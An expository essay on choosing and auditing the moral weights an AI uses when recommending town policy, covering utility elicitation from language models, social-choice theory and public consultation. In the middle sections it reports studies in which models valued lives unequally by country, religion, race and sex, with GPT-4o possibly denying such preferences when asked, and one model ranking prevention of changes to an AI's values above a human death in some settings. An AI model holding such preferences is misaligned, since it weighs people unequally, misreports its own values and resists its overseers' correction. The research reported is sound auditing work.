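Pivato traces this approach to Sen, who allowed the weights in a utilitarian sum to take any value within limits. One option ranks above another only if it does so under all the permitted weights. This partial ranking settles at least as many cases as the rule that a change is better when it helps someone and hurts nobody. That rule already eliminates z and w. A range of 0.5 to 2 eliminates no other options here, while a range of 1 to 3 also eliminates x.

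In his 2009 paper, Pivato develops this idea from a partial ranking of people in situations rather than from numbers. The ranking puts Zara above Juan but leaves many closer pairs unranked. His main requirement is only that, however well off one person is, another would be better off in some situation, possibly an extreme one, and worse off in some other. He shows that even very weak comparisons can narrow the choice to a small part of the options for which no alternative would help one person without hurting another.

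Two plans that such a ranking leaves unranked are not tied. If x and y were tied, a small bonus for Ana under x would make x better. But if k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, a bonus worth 0.01 to her moves the threshold for k from 0.9 to 0.91, and the AI still can't rank the two. The AI runs the same check whether the value of k is unknown or there is no fact about it, but it should ask for more data only if there is a fact to find and the data could help estimate k.

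### Reading weights from a finished system

A town that has bought an AI can run the same arithmetic in reverse to find the weights implied by the AI's recommendations, even if nobody wrote them down.

Suppose the town asks the AI to choose between plan x and a draw that gives y with probability q and otherwise w. If the AI adds up utilities, x scores 1 and the draw scores q × (0.1 + k). The town raises q until the AI switches to the draw. If it switches at 0.625, then 0.1 + k must be 1/0.625, or 1.6, and k is 1.5. Repeating the test with other plans would show whether the AI's choices fit a single k.

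This measures only the product of moral weight and conversion factor, not either one alone.

Rules without explicit weights can also imply them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximizing total welfare with a guaranteed minimum for each person is equivalent to maximizing a sum that gives extra weight to the people the guarantee protects. Suppose k is 1 and the town guarantees Ana an expected utility of at least 0.5. The AI can no longer choose y with certainty. Its best option is a lottery that gives y a probability of 5/9, and the guarantee raises Ana's implied weight from 1 to 1.11.

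The best-known attempt to read such weights from language models is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed each model two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and made it answer A or B. For most experiments they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes, because some models pick the same letter whenever they are close to indifferent. They then gave each outcome o an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o) that fitted the choices best:

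P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes with different numbers of lives from different countries. For each country they fitted a curve:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

The numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same utility give an exchange rate between those lives. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 10 American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. American lives also ranked below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani lives. The rate between religious groups was roughly 10 Christian lives to one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. The forum post *frontier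 llm race sex exchange rates* describes a later rerun with newer models, only one of which valued lives approximately equally across race and sex.

A rate of 10 to 1 sounds like an enormous bias, but the formula can produce it from a small one. The number of American lives that match one Japanese life is

N = e^(gap ÷ a)

where the gap is the difference between the two countries' values of b, and a is the slope of the American curve. A gap of 2.3 with a slope of 1 gives 10 lives. So does a gap of 0.23 with a slope of 0.1. In the second case the model barely prefers Japanese lives, but it also barely cares how many people are saved. A slight error in the gap then matters a great deal, since a gap of 0.3 would give 20 lives. An auditor should therefore report the slope along with the rate. A model that hardly distinguishes one death from ten has a fault, but it is a different fault from national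 bias.

### Whether the implied weights are stable

Mazeika and colleagues checked their utilities by translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them, adding typing errors, changing the labels and placing the questions after long software logs. The results stayed highly correlated. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices that had not been used to fit them. But forced choices are easier to predict than a model's behaviour when it has work to do, and the paper reports a gap between the two.

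Other tests changed more than the wording. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some countries' lives over others', much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

It isn't obvious which answers to believe. The forced choices may magnify a leaning too slight to affect a real decision. Or the model may have learned to give neutral answers when asked about equality, while its other choices follow the ranking. An auditor could test these explanations by keeping the neutral option but making the numbers unequal. A model that values lives equally should choose five American lives over one Japanese life, not the neutral option.

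In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Each model made 122,500 choices, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting.

The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between settings. The rank correlation averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, so a model that ranked saving a life above receiving money in one setting usually did so in the others. The exchange rates varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For money against human lives, the highest was 1.89 times the lowest.

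These figures compare the two most extreme of five settings. Between two typical settings, the median shift was a factor of 1.55. The ratios also become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which probably explains some of the largest shifts. Even so, the setting matters more than the wording. In a separate experiment on attitudes to countries, changing the task made a statistically significant difference to Llama-3.3-70B in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30.

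Some shifts changed the ranking of important outcomes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

Asking the AI a question with no task doesn't give a neutral reading either. Trhlik and colleagues found that this setting was often an outlier, not an average of the rest. A town should therefore test its AI on the job it will do, with the instructions and documents it will have. If the implied k is 0.6 when the AI answers a question with no task and 2.47 times as high when it drafts a report for the council, the AI will favour x in the test and y in the report.

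## Whether the weights are a value choice, and whose

The weights behind the AI's recommendations contain a value judgment, but that doesn't imply that no data bear on them or that the designer is the one who makes the judgment. Once the town knows that the recommendations imply a k of, say, 1.5, someone will ask where the number came from. A common answer makes all three claims by calling it the designer's value choice, which no data could settle.

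### What a perfect meter would leave open

Suppose the town decides to compare felt satisfaction and has a meter that measures it perfectly, on one scale for everyone. The town then knows every conversion factor c_i. Ana is currently at 3 and Ben at 6. Plan x, early closing, would raise Ana to 4 and leave Ben at 6. Plan y, late bars with soundproof windows, would raise Ana to 3.1 and Ben to 7.2.

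| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| y | 3.1 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 22.3 |

Plan y has the higher sum, but x is better for whoever ends up worse off. Multiplying people's satisfaction is a compromise between these rules, and it also favours x. At the starting levels, it counts a small gain to Ana twice as much as an equal gain to Ben, because she has half his satisfaction. We can use the meter to fill in the table, but not to choose which column to use. That choice depends on the moral weights m_i, and on whether a person's weight should fall as they become better off.

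Someone also has to decide whose satisfaction to include. Suppose Dora lives just outside the town boundary, where she can hear the bars, and would gain 0.5 from x and nothing from y. If the town counts her gain, x has the higher total, 10.5 to 10.3. If the town leaves her out, it gives her a moral weight of zero. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note that small children and non-human animals may need other people to represent them because they can't easily communicate their preferences.

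Because an AI's recommendations reveal only the product of m_i and c_i, people can agree about them for different reasons. Suppose there is no meter and two councillors both want k to be 1.5. One believes that Ben feels 1.5 times as much as Ana per unit of his scale, and wants to count everyone's feelings equally. The other believes that Ben feels half as much as Ana, but wants musicians to count triple because the town needs its music scene. They will agree about every plan. If good evidence then puts the ratio of feelings at 0.5, the councillor who wants equal weights has to switch from y to x, while the one who favours musicians can stay with y.

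Hammond wouldn't separate m_i from c_i in this way, because he thinks interpersonal comparisons express ethical preferences. The opposing view is that the comparisons are factual and only their use is ethical. Cruelty is a reason to prefer the factual view, at least if utility means felt satisfaction. A torturer can agree that his victim's suffering far exceeds his own enjoyment and carry on without contradicting himself. If the comparison expressed an ethical preference, agreeing with it would commit him to wanting to stop.

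Hammond could reply that by "utility" he means whatever an ethical decision should take into account, not a feeling. Comparisons of utility are then ethical by definition. But the torturer's remark about suffering is still factual, and the town can still look for evidence about who suffers more.

### Robbins's gulf between facts and values

Robbins thought that a "logical gulf" separates economics, which deals with facts, from ethics. In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, Mongin (2008) finds two arguments for this separation in Robbins's *Essay* and concludes that neither supports it.

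The philosopher David Hume's principle is that nobody can deduce what ought to be from premises that only state what is. Mongin points out that this doesn't stop an economist from starting with both facts and values. The principle also isn't special to values. In an example that Mongin takes from the philosopher Charles Pigden, no conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention hedgehogs (apart from trivial cases), but that doesn't mean hedgehogs need a separate science. Hume's principle allows the weighted sum because its recommendation follows from moral weights, which are value premises, together with conversion factors, which are factual premises, at least on the factual view.

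Robbins's other argument comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a scientist can study the means to someone's end without judging the end. This would work if the council had asked for the cheapest way to give every resident seven hours of quiet, but it asked which closing time is best. Mongin considers a politician who asks for a better way to levy taxes with a balanced budget, without saying more. The economist then has to construct the ranking of outcomes, and Mongin agrees with Arrow, Sen and the economist Abram Bergson that this takes value judgments. Bergson counted even the Pareto principle as one. If he was right, the AI relies on a value judgment even when it rejects the late bars without windows because adding windows would help Ana and leave Ben no worse off.

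Mongin adds that a comparison might be factual but untestable, in which case a ban on value judgments wouldn't exclude it.

Scarantino asks whether values also affect the factual side. He describes the philosopher Heather Douglas's study of research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Three groups of pathologists, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, interpreted the same evidence of liver cancer in rats differently, and Douglas connected the differences to changing views about regulating chemicals. Values can also affect how much evidence someone demands. If the AI recommends y when k is really below 0.9, Ana loses sleep for too small a benefit to Ben. If it recommends x when k is above 0.9, Ben loses his late nights for too small a benefit to Ana. How sure the AI should be before recommending either plan depends on which mistake is worse.

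The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists should report how well the evidence supports a hypothesis and leave it to others to accept or reject it. An AI could follow this advice by reporting, for instance, that k is 70 per cent likely to be above 0.9 on stated assumptions. Scarantino leaves the dispute open, but he distinguishes moral values from the values scientists use to choose theories, such as accuracy, simplicity and broad scope. A developer who adopts the same-conversion assumption because it is simple has made a value judgment of this scientific kind, but has not yet judged how much Ana should count.

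### Facts that count against a weighting

List concludes that people can get from the evidence to a comparison of utilities "non-arbitrarily (though not purely empirically)". It goes beyond the evidence to declare certain states of affairs worth the same to everyone, or to make the same-conversion assumption, but there are reasons for taking either step. List thinks this is enough to show that comparisons are possible, even if there is no independent fact for them to match.

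List's conclusion is plausible, but it may not settle the town's choice, because conflicting options can each have good reasons behind them. When the town declared that a secure home was worth the same to everyone, k was 0.5 and x won. When it assumed that everyone used the life-satisfaction scale in the same way, k was 1.35 and y won. Both methods are non-arbitrary by List's standard. He models the problem on translation, where long-standing conventions settle what the evidence leaves open. But Robbins objected that conventions about other people's satisfactions vary.

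Facts can still discredit the reason for a particular weighting. Suppose a councillor wants Ana to count half as much as Ben because people who live near bars supposedly stop noticing the noise. If a sleep monitor shows that Ana still wakes six times a night after ten years on the river, the councillor loses that reason. The monitor doesn't show what Ana's weight should be, and the councillor can still look for another reason to halve it.

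If ratings, behaviour and bodily measurements showed no difference between the castes, Robbins's man of high caste could still insist that his caste feels more than it shows, but he would have no evidence for it. He could also give up the factual claim and say that his caste's satisfaction should count ten times as much. Everyone could then see that he was asking them to accept a value judgment.

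Mongin's point about Hume's principle helps explain how facts can rule out a way of weighing people. Value statements often have factual consequences. The classic example is that if someone ought to do something, they can do it. Suppose a rule says that the AI ought to weigh people by exactly how much they suffer. If no evidence could reveal how much each person suffers, the AI can't follow the rule, so it isn't true that it ought to. The facts exclude this rule but don't provide a replacement.

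People can also argue about a weighting by working out its consequences. If musicians count triple, an evening lost by one musician outweighs the same loss to two nurses. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to revise the weight, though a committed supporter of the music scene may accept it. Robbins wrote that when people disagree about ends "it is a case of thy blood or mine", unless they agree to live and let live. Mongin replies that this view would need the support of emotivism, the theory that value statements only express feelings or attitudes. He notes that most recent philosophers reject emotivism, and that even those who accept it would probably agree that people can discuss values rationally.

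### Asking Ana and Ben

The designer doesn't have to choose the weights alone, because the AI could ask the people affected. For example, it could put Ana's and Ben's utilities on scales from 0 to 1, then ask each of them how to divide a total weight of 1. It needs the scales first because a weight has no definite meaning until the utilities it multiplies have a scale. Ana might propose 0.7 for herself and 0.3 for Ben, while Ben might propose 0.4 for Ana and 0.6 for himself.

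To combine the proposals, the AI has to decide how much each one counts, which is another question about weights. A simple average would give Ana a weight of 0.55, but it assumes that the two proposals deserve equal influence. If the AI asks Ana and Ben about that too, it will have two more answers to combine, and so on without end.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed a model that offers a way out. Lehrer, in *Consensus in art and science*, describes it as a way to combine probabilities. The members of a community give each other weights of respect, and they use these weights to average their probabilities until they converge. Ana and Ben can try the same thing with their proposals, each treating the division they proposed as the respect they have for the two opinions. In the first round, Ana's figure for her own share becomes

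0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

and Ben's figure for Ana's share becomes

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52

They then average the new figures in the same way:

| Round | Ana's share according to Ana | Ana's share according to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.567 |
| Limit | 0.571 | 0.571 |

Each round shrinks the gap to 30 per cent of its previous size. We can also find the limit directly. Let a be the final influence of Ana's original proposal, and 1 − a that of Ben's. Ana's final share is then 0.7a + 0.4(1 − a). Because she and Ben used the same numbers for shares and for influence, this must equal a, so a = 4/7. Ben gets 3/7, k is 0.75, and the AI recommends x.

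This procedure rewards selfishness. For two people, the general result is

Ana's final share = what Ben gives Ana ÷ (what Ben gives Ana + what Ana gives Ben)

so each of them does better by giving less. If Ben keeps 0.8 for himself instead of 0.6, Ana's share falls to 0.4, k rises to 1.5 and y wins. If he keeps everything while Ana still gives him 0.3, he ends up with all the weight. If they both keep everything, their figures never move. Lehrer notes that convergence depends on how the members are connected, and two people who give each other no weight have no connection.

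The procedure also treats how much Ana respects Ben's judgment and how much she thinks his interests matter as one question. She might think that Ben is a poor judge of fairness and still believe that his evenings matter as much as her sleep. If the AI asked the two questions separately, and Ana and Ben both proposed equal shares, the averaging would give equal shares no matter how little they respected each other's judgment.

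Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, conclude that models like this have trouble producing a rational consensus about unknown facts but are promising for disagreements that aren't factual. A dispute about moral weights is of the second kind. But the result doesn't gain any authority from the numbers converging. Somebody decided that only Ana and Ben would take part, that they would average their views instead of arguing further, and that the same weights would apply in every round. If Ana and Ben both accepted these terms beforehand, knowing that either of them might lose, they have a reason to accept the outcome. If Ben never accepted them, he can agree that the arithmetic is correct and still ask why it should decide when the bars close.

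### What people judge to be a fair compromise

The town might instead look for a rule that most people consider fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared adding up outcomes with multiplying them. They asked US adults to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to pick the best compromise. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, make medical visits cheaper or lengthen lives.

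In one scenario, a proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another saved all three groups $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

When the two rules disagreed in the main set of scenarios, participants mostly chose the product's proposal. Without charts, they picked it 54 per cent of the time and the sum's proposal 17 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent for each. Other participants saw a chart in which area represented the sum, a chart in which volume represented the product, or both. In these three conditions, they chose the product's proposal between 67 and 76 per cent of the time, even when they saw only the chart of the sum. The product also did better than a rule that protects the worst-off group, and at least as well as a range of rules that subtract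 a penalty for inequality from the sum.

Some participants may have found the numbers hard to follow. When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants without charts picked it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 76 per cent for those with charts. Moore and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its choices also favoured the product, but when the rules agreed in the main set, it did better than chance in only one of four conditions, so a model like that couldn't have replaced the human participants.

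Moore and colleagues interpret the results as favoring contractualism, which looks for a solution everyone could agree to, over utilitarianism. This may go too far because, as they note, multiplying outcomes gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. A utilitarian who thinks the first $51 off a bill does more good than the next $50 could therefore also pick the equal proposal. The product also depends on the starting point. If both proposals saved every group another $100, the unequal one would have the higher product, about 4.1 million against 3.4 million.

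The experiment can't help the town find k, because the participants saw everything in dollars, minutes, days or years and never had to judge whether a dollar meant more to one group than to another. The experiment does suggest that many people dislike a compromise that gives one group almost nothing, even if the total is larger. When Moore and colleagues applied the two rules to existing collections of moral judgments, the rules gave different results in 15 per cent of cases in one collection, but in about 1 per cent or fewer in two others.

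If most residents share this view of fairness, the town has a reason to avoid plans that leave someone with almost nothing, because people accept a decision more easily when they consider it fair. But agreement doesn't make a rule right. In Robbins's caste society, a large majority might agree that the high caste should count for more, and the people who counted for less would still have a complaint.

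### Who should decide

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that an AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices and beliefs, because people can be mistaken. He doesn't conclude that the designers should decide instead. Because people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find fair principles that they can endorse, so that nobody simply imposes their values on the rest. He considers three ways to find such principles.

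One approach is to start from human rights, which people in many traditions support for different reasons. Rights could limit what the AI trades off, for example by ruling out a plan that endangers someone's life, however many people would enjoy it. But Gabriel notes that the most widely accepted rights are those against being harmed, and these don't give guidance in every situation. They probably allow the bars to close at either ten or two.

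The philosopher John Rawls proposed a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. With the meter's numbers, someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben can expect 5 from x and 5.15 from y, so Harsanyi's reasoning favours y. Rawls instead thought people would protect themselves against ending up worst off, which favours x. Without the meter, a person behind the veil couldn't tell how being Ana under x compares with being Ben under y. The veil can help Ana and Ben think impartially about moral weights, but it doesn't supply the conversion factors.

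The last approach is to combine people's views, either by continuously adding up their preferences or through discussion and votes on general principles. Gabriel sees serious problems with the continuous version, since people's preferences are often inconsistent and change with how the choice is described. The advantage of discussion and voting is that a vote can show that people have endorsed a principle, such as giving everyone equal weight. Their endorsement may make the principle binding on them in a way that a designer's reasons alone would not, even if those reasons were excellent.

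Conitzer and colleagues also want public input to replace the designer's discretion. They point to constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. The researchers who introduced the method said they picked theirs "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues argue that choosing more systematically would probably be fairer, give more accurate answers to factual questions and win broader support. A developer could consult a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the people affected elect representatives.

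The same work contains an example that shows how much discretion remains after everyone has voted. In this version of it, 23 people rank three ways of weighing residents' interests:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equal weights | Extra for the worse off | Extra for long-term residents |
| 4 | Equal weights | Extra for long-term residents | Extra for the worse off |
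| 9 | Extra for the worse off | Extra for long-term residents | Equal weights |
| 4 | Extra for long-term residents | Equal weights | Extra for the worse off |
| 2 | Extra for long-term residents | Extra for the worse off | Equal weights |

Under the Borda count, extra weight for long-term residents wins with 25 points, against 24 for extra weight for the worse off and 20 for equal weights. Under instant runoff, extra weight for long-term residents is eliminated first because it has the fewest first choices, and equal weights then beat extra weight for the worse off by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time, and here the majorities form a cycle. Equal weights beat extra weight for the worse off by 12 to 11, extra weight for the worse off beats extra weight for long-term residents by 13 to 10, and extra weight for long-term residents beats equal weights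 by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these victories, so extra weight for the worse off wins. Each option wins under one of the three methods, so whoever chooses the method determines which weights are used.

Public procedures have other weaknesses. A majority can vote to give a minority less weight, and people may agree on a word without agreeing on what it requires. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness, but substantial disagreement about how to interpret and apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the guidelines, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

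A designer who decides alone has most of the same problems. The designer still has to pick a rule, may undervalue a minority or have a narrow idea of fairness, and usually can't be voted out by the people affected. It would probably be better for the town to divide the work. Researchers can estimate the conversion factors and state their assumptions, and the designer can show how the recommendation changes with k. The elected council can then set the moral weights in public, within limits that protect people's rights, so that even if Ben loses, he knows who decided and how to challenge the decision.

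Developers have started to consult the public, though mostly about how a chatbot should behave and not about how to weigh one person's loss against another's. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In August 2025 OpenAI published a consultation of more than 1,000 people around the world. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed some parts that conflicted with those views.

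OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which disagreements should lead to changes. Participants in a consultation like this can influence the weights, but they control them only if the developer commits beforehand to a rule for turning their answers into changes.
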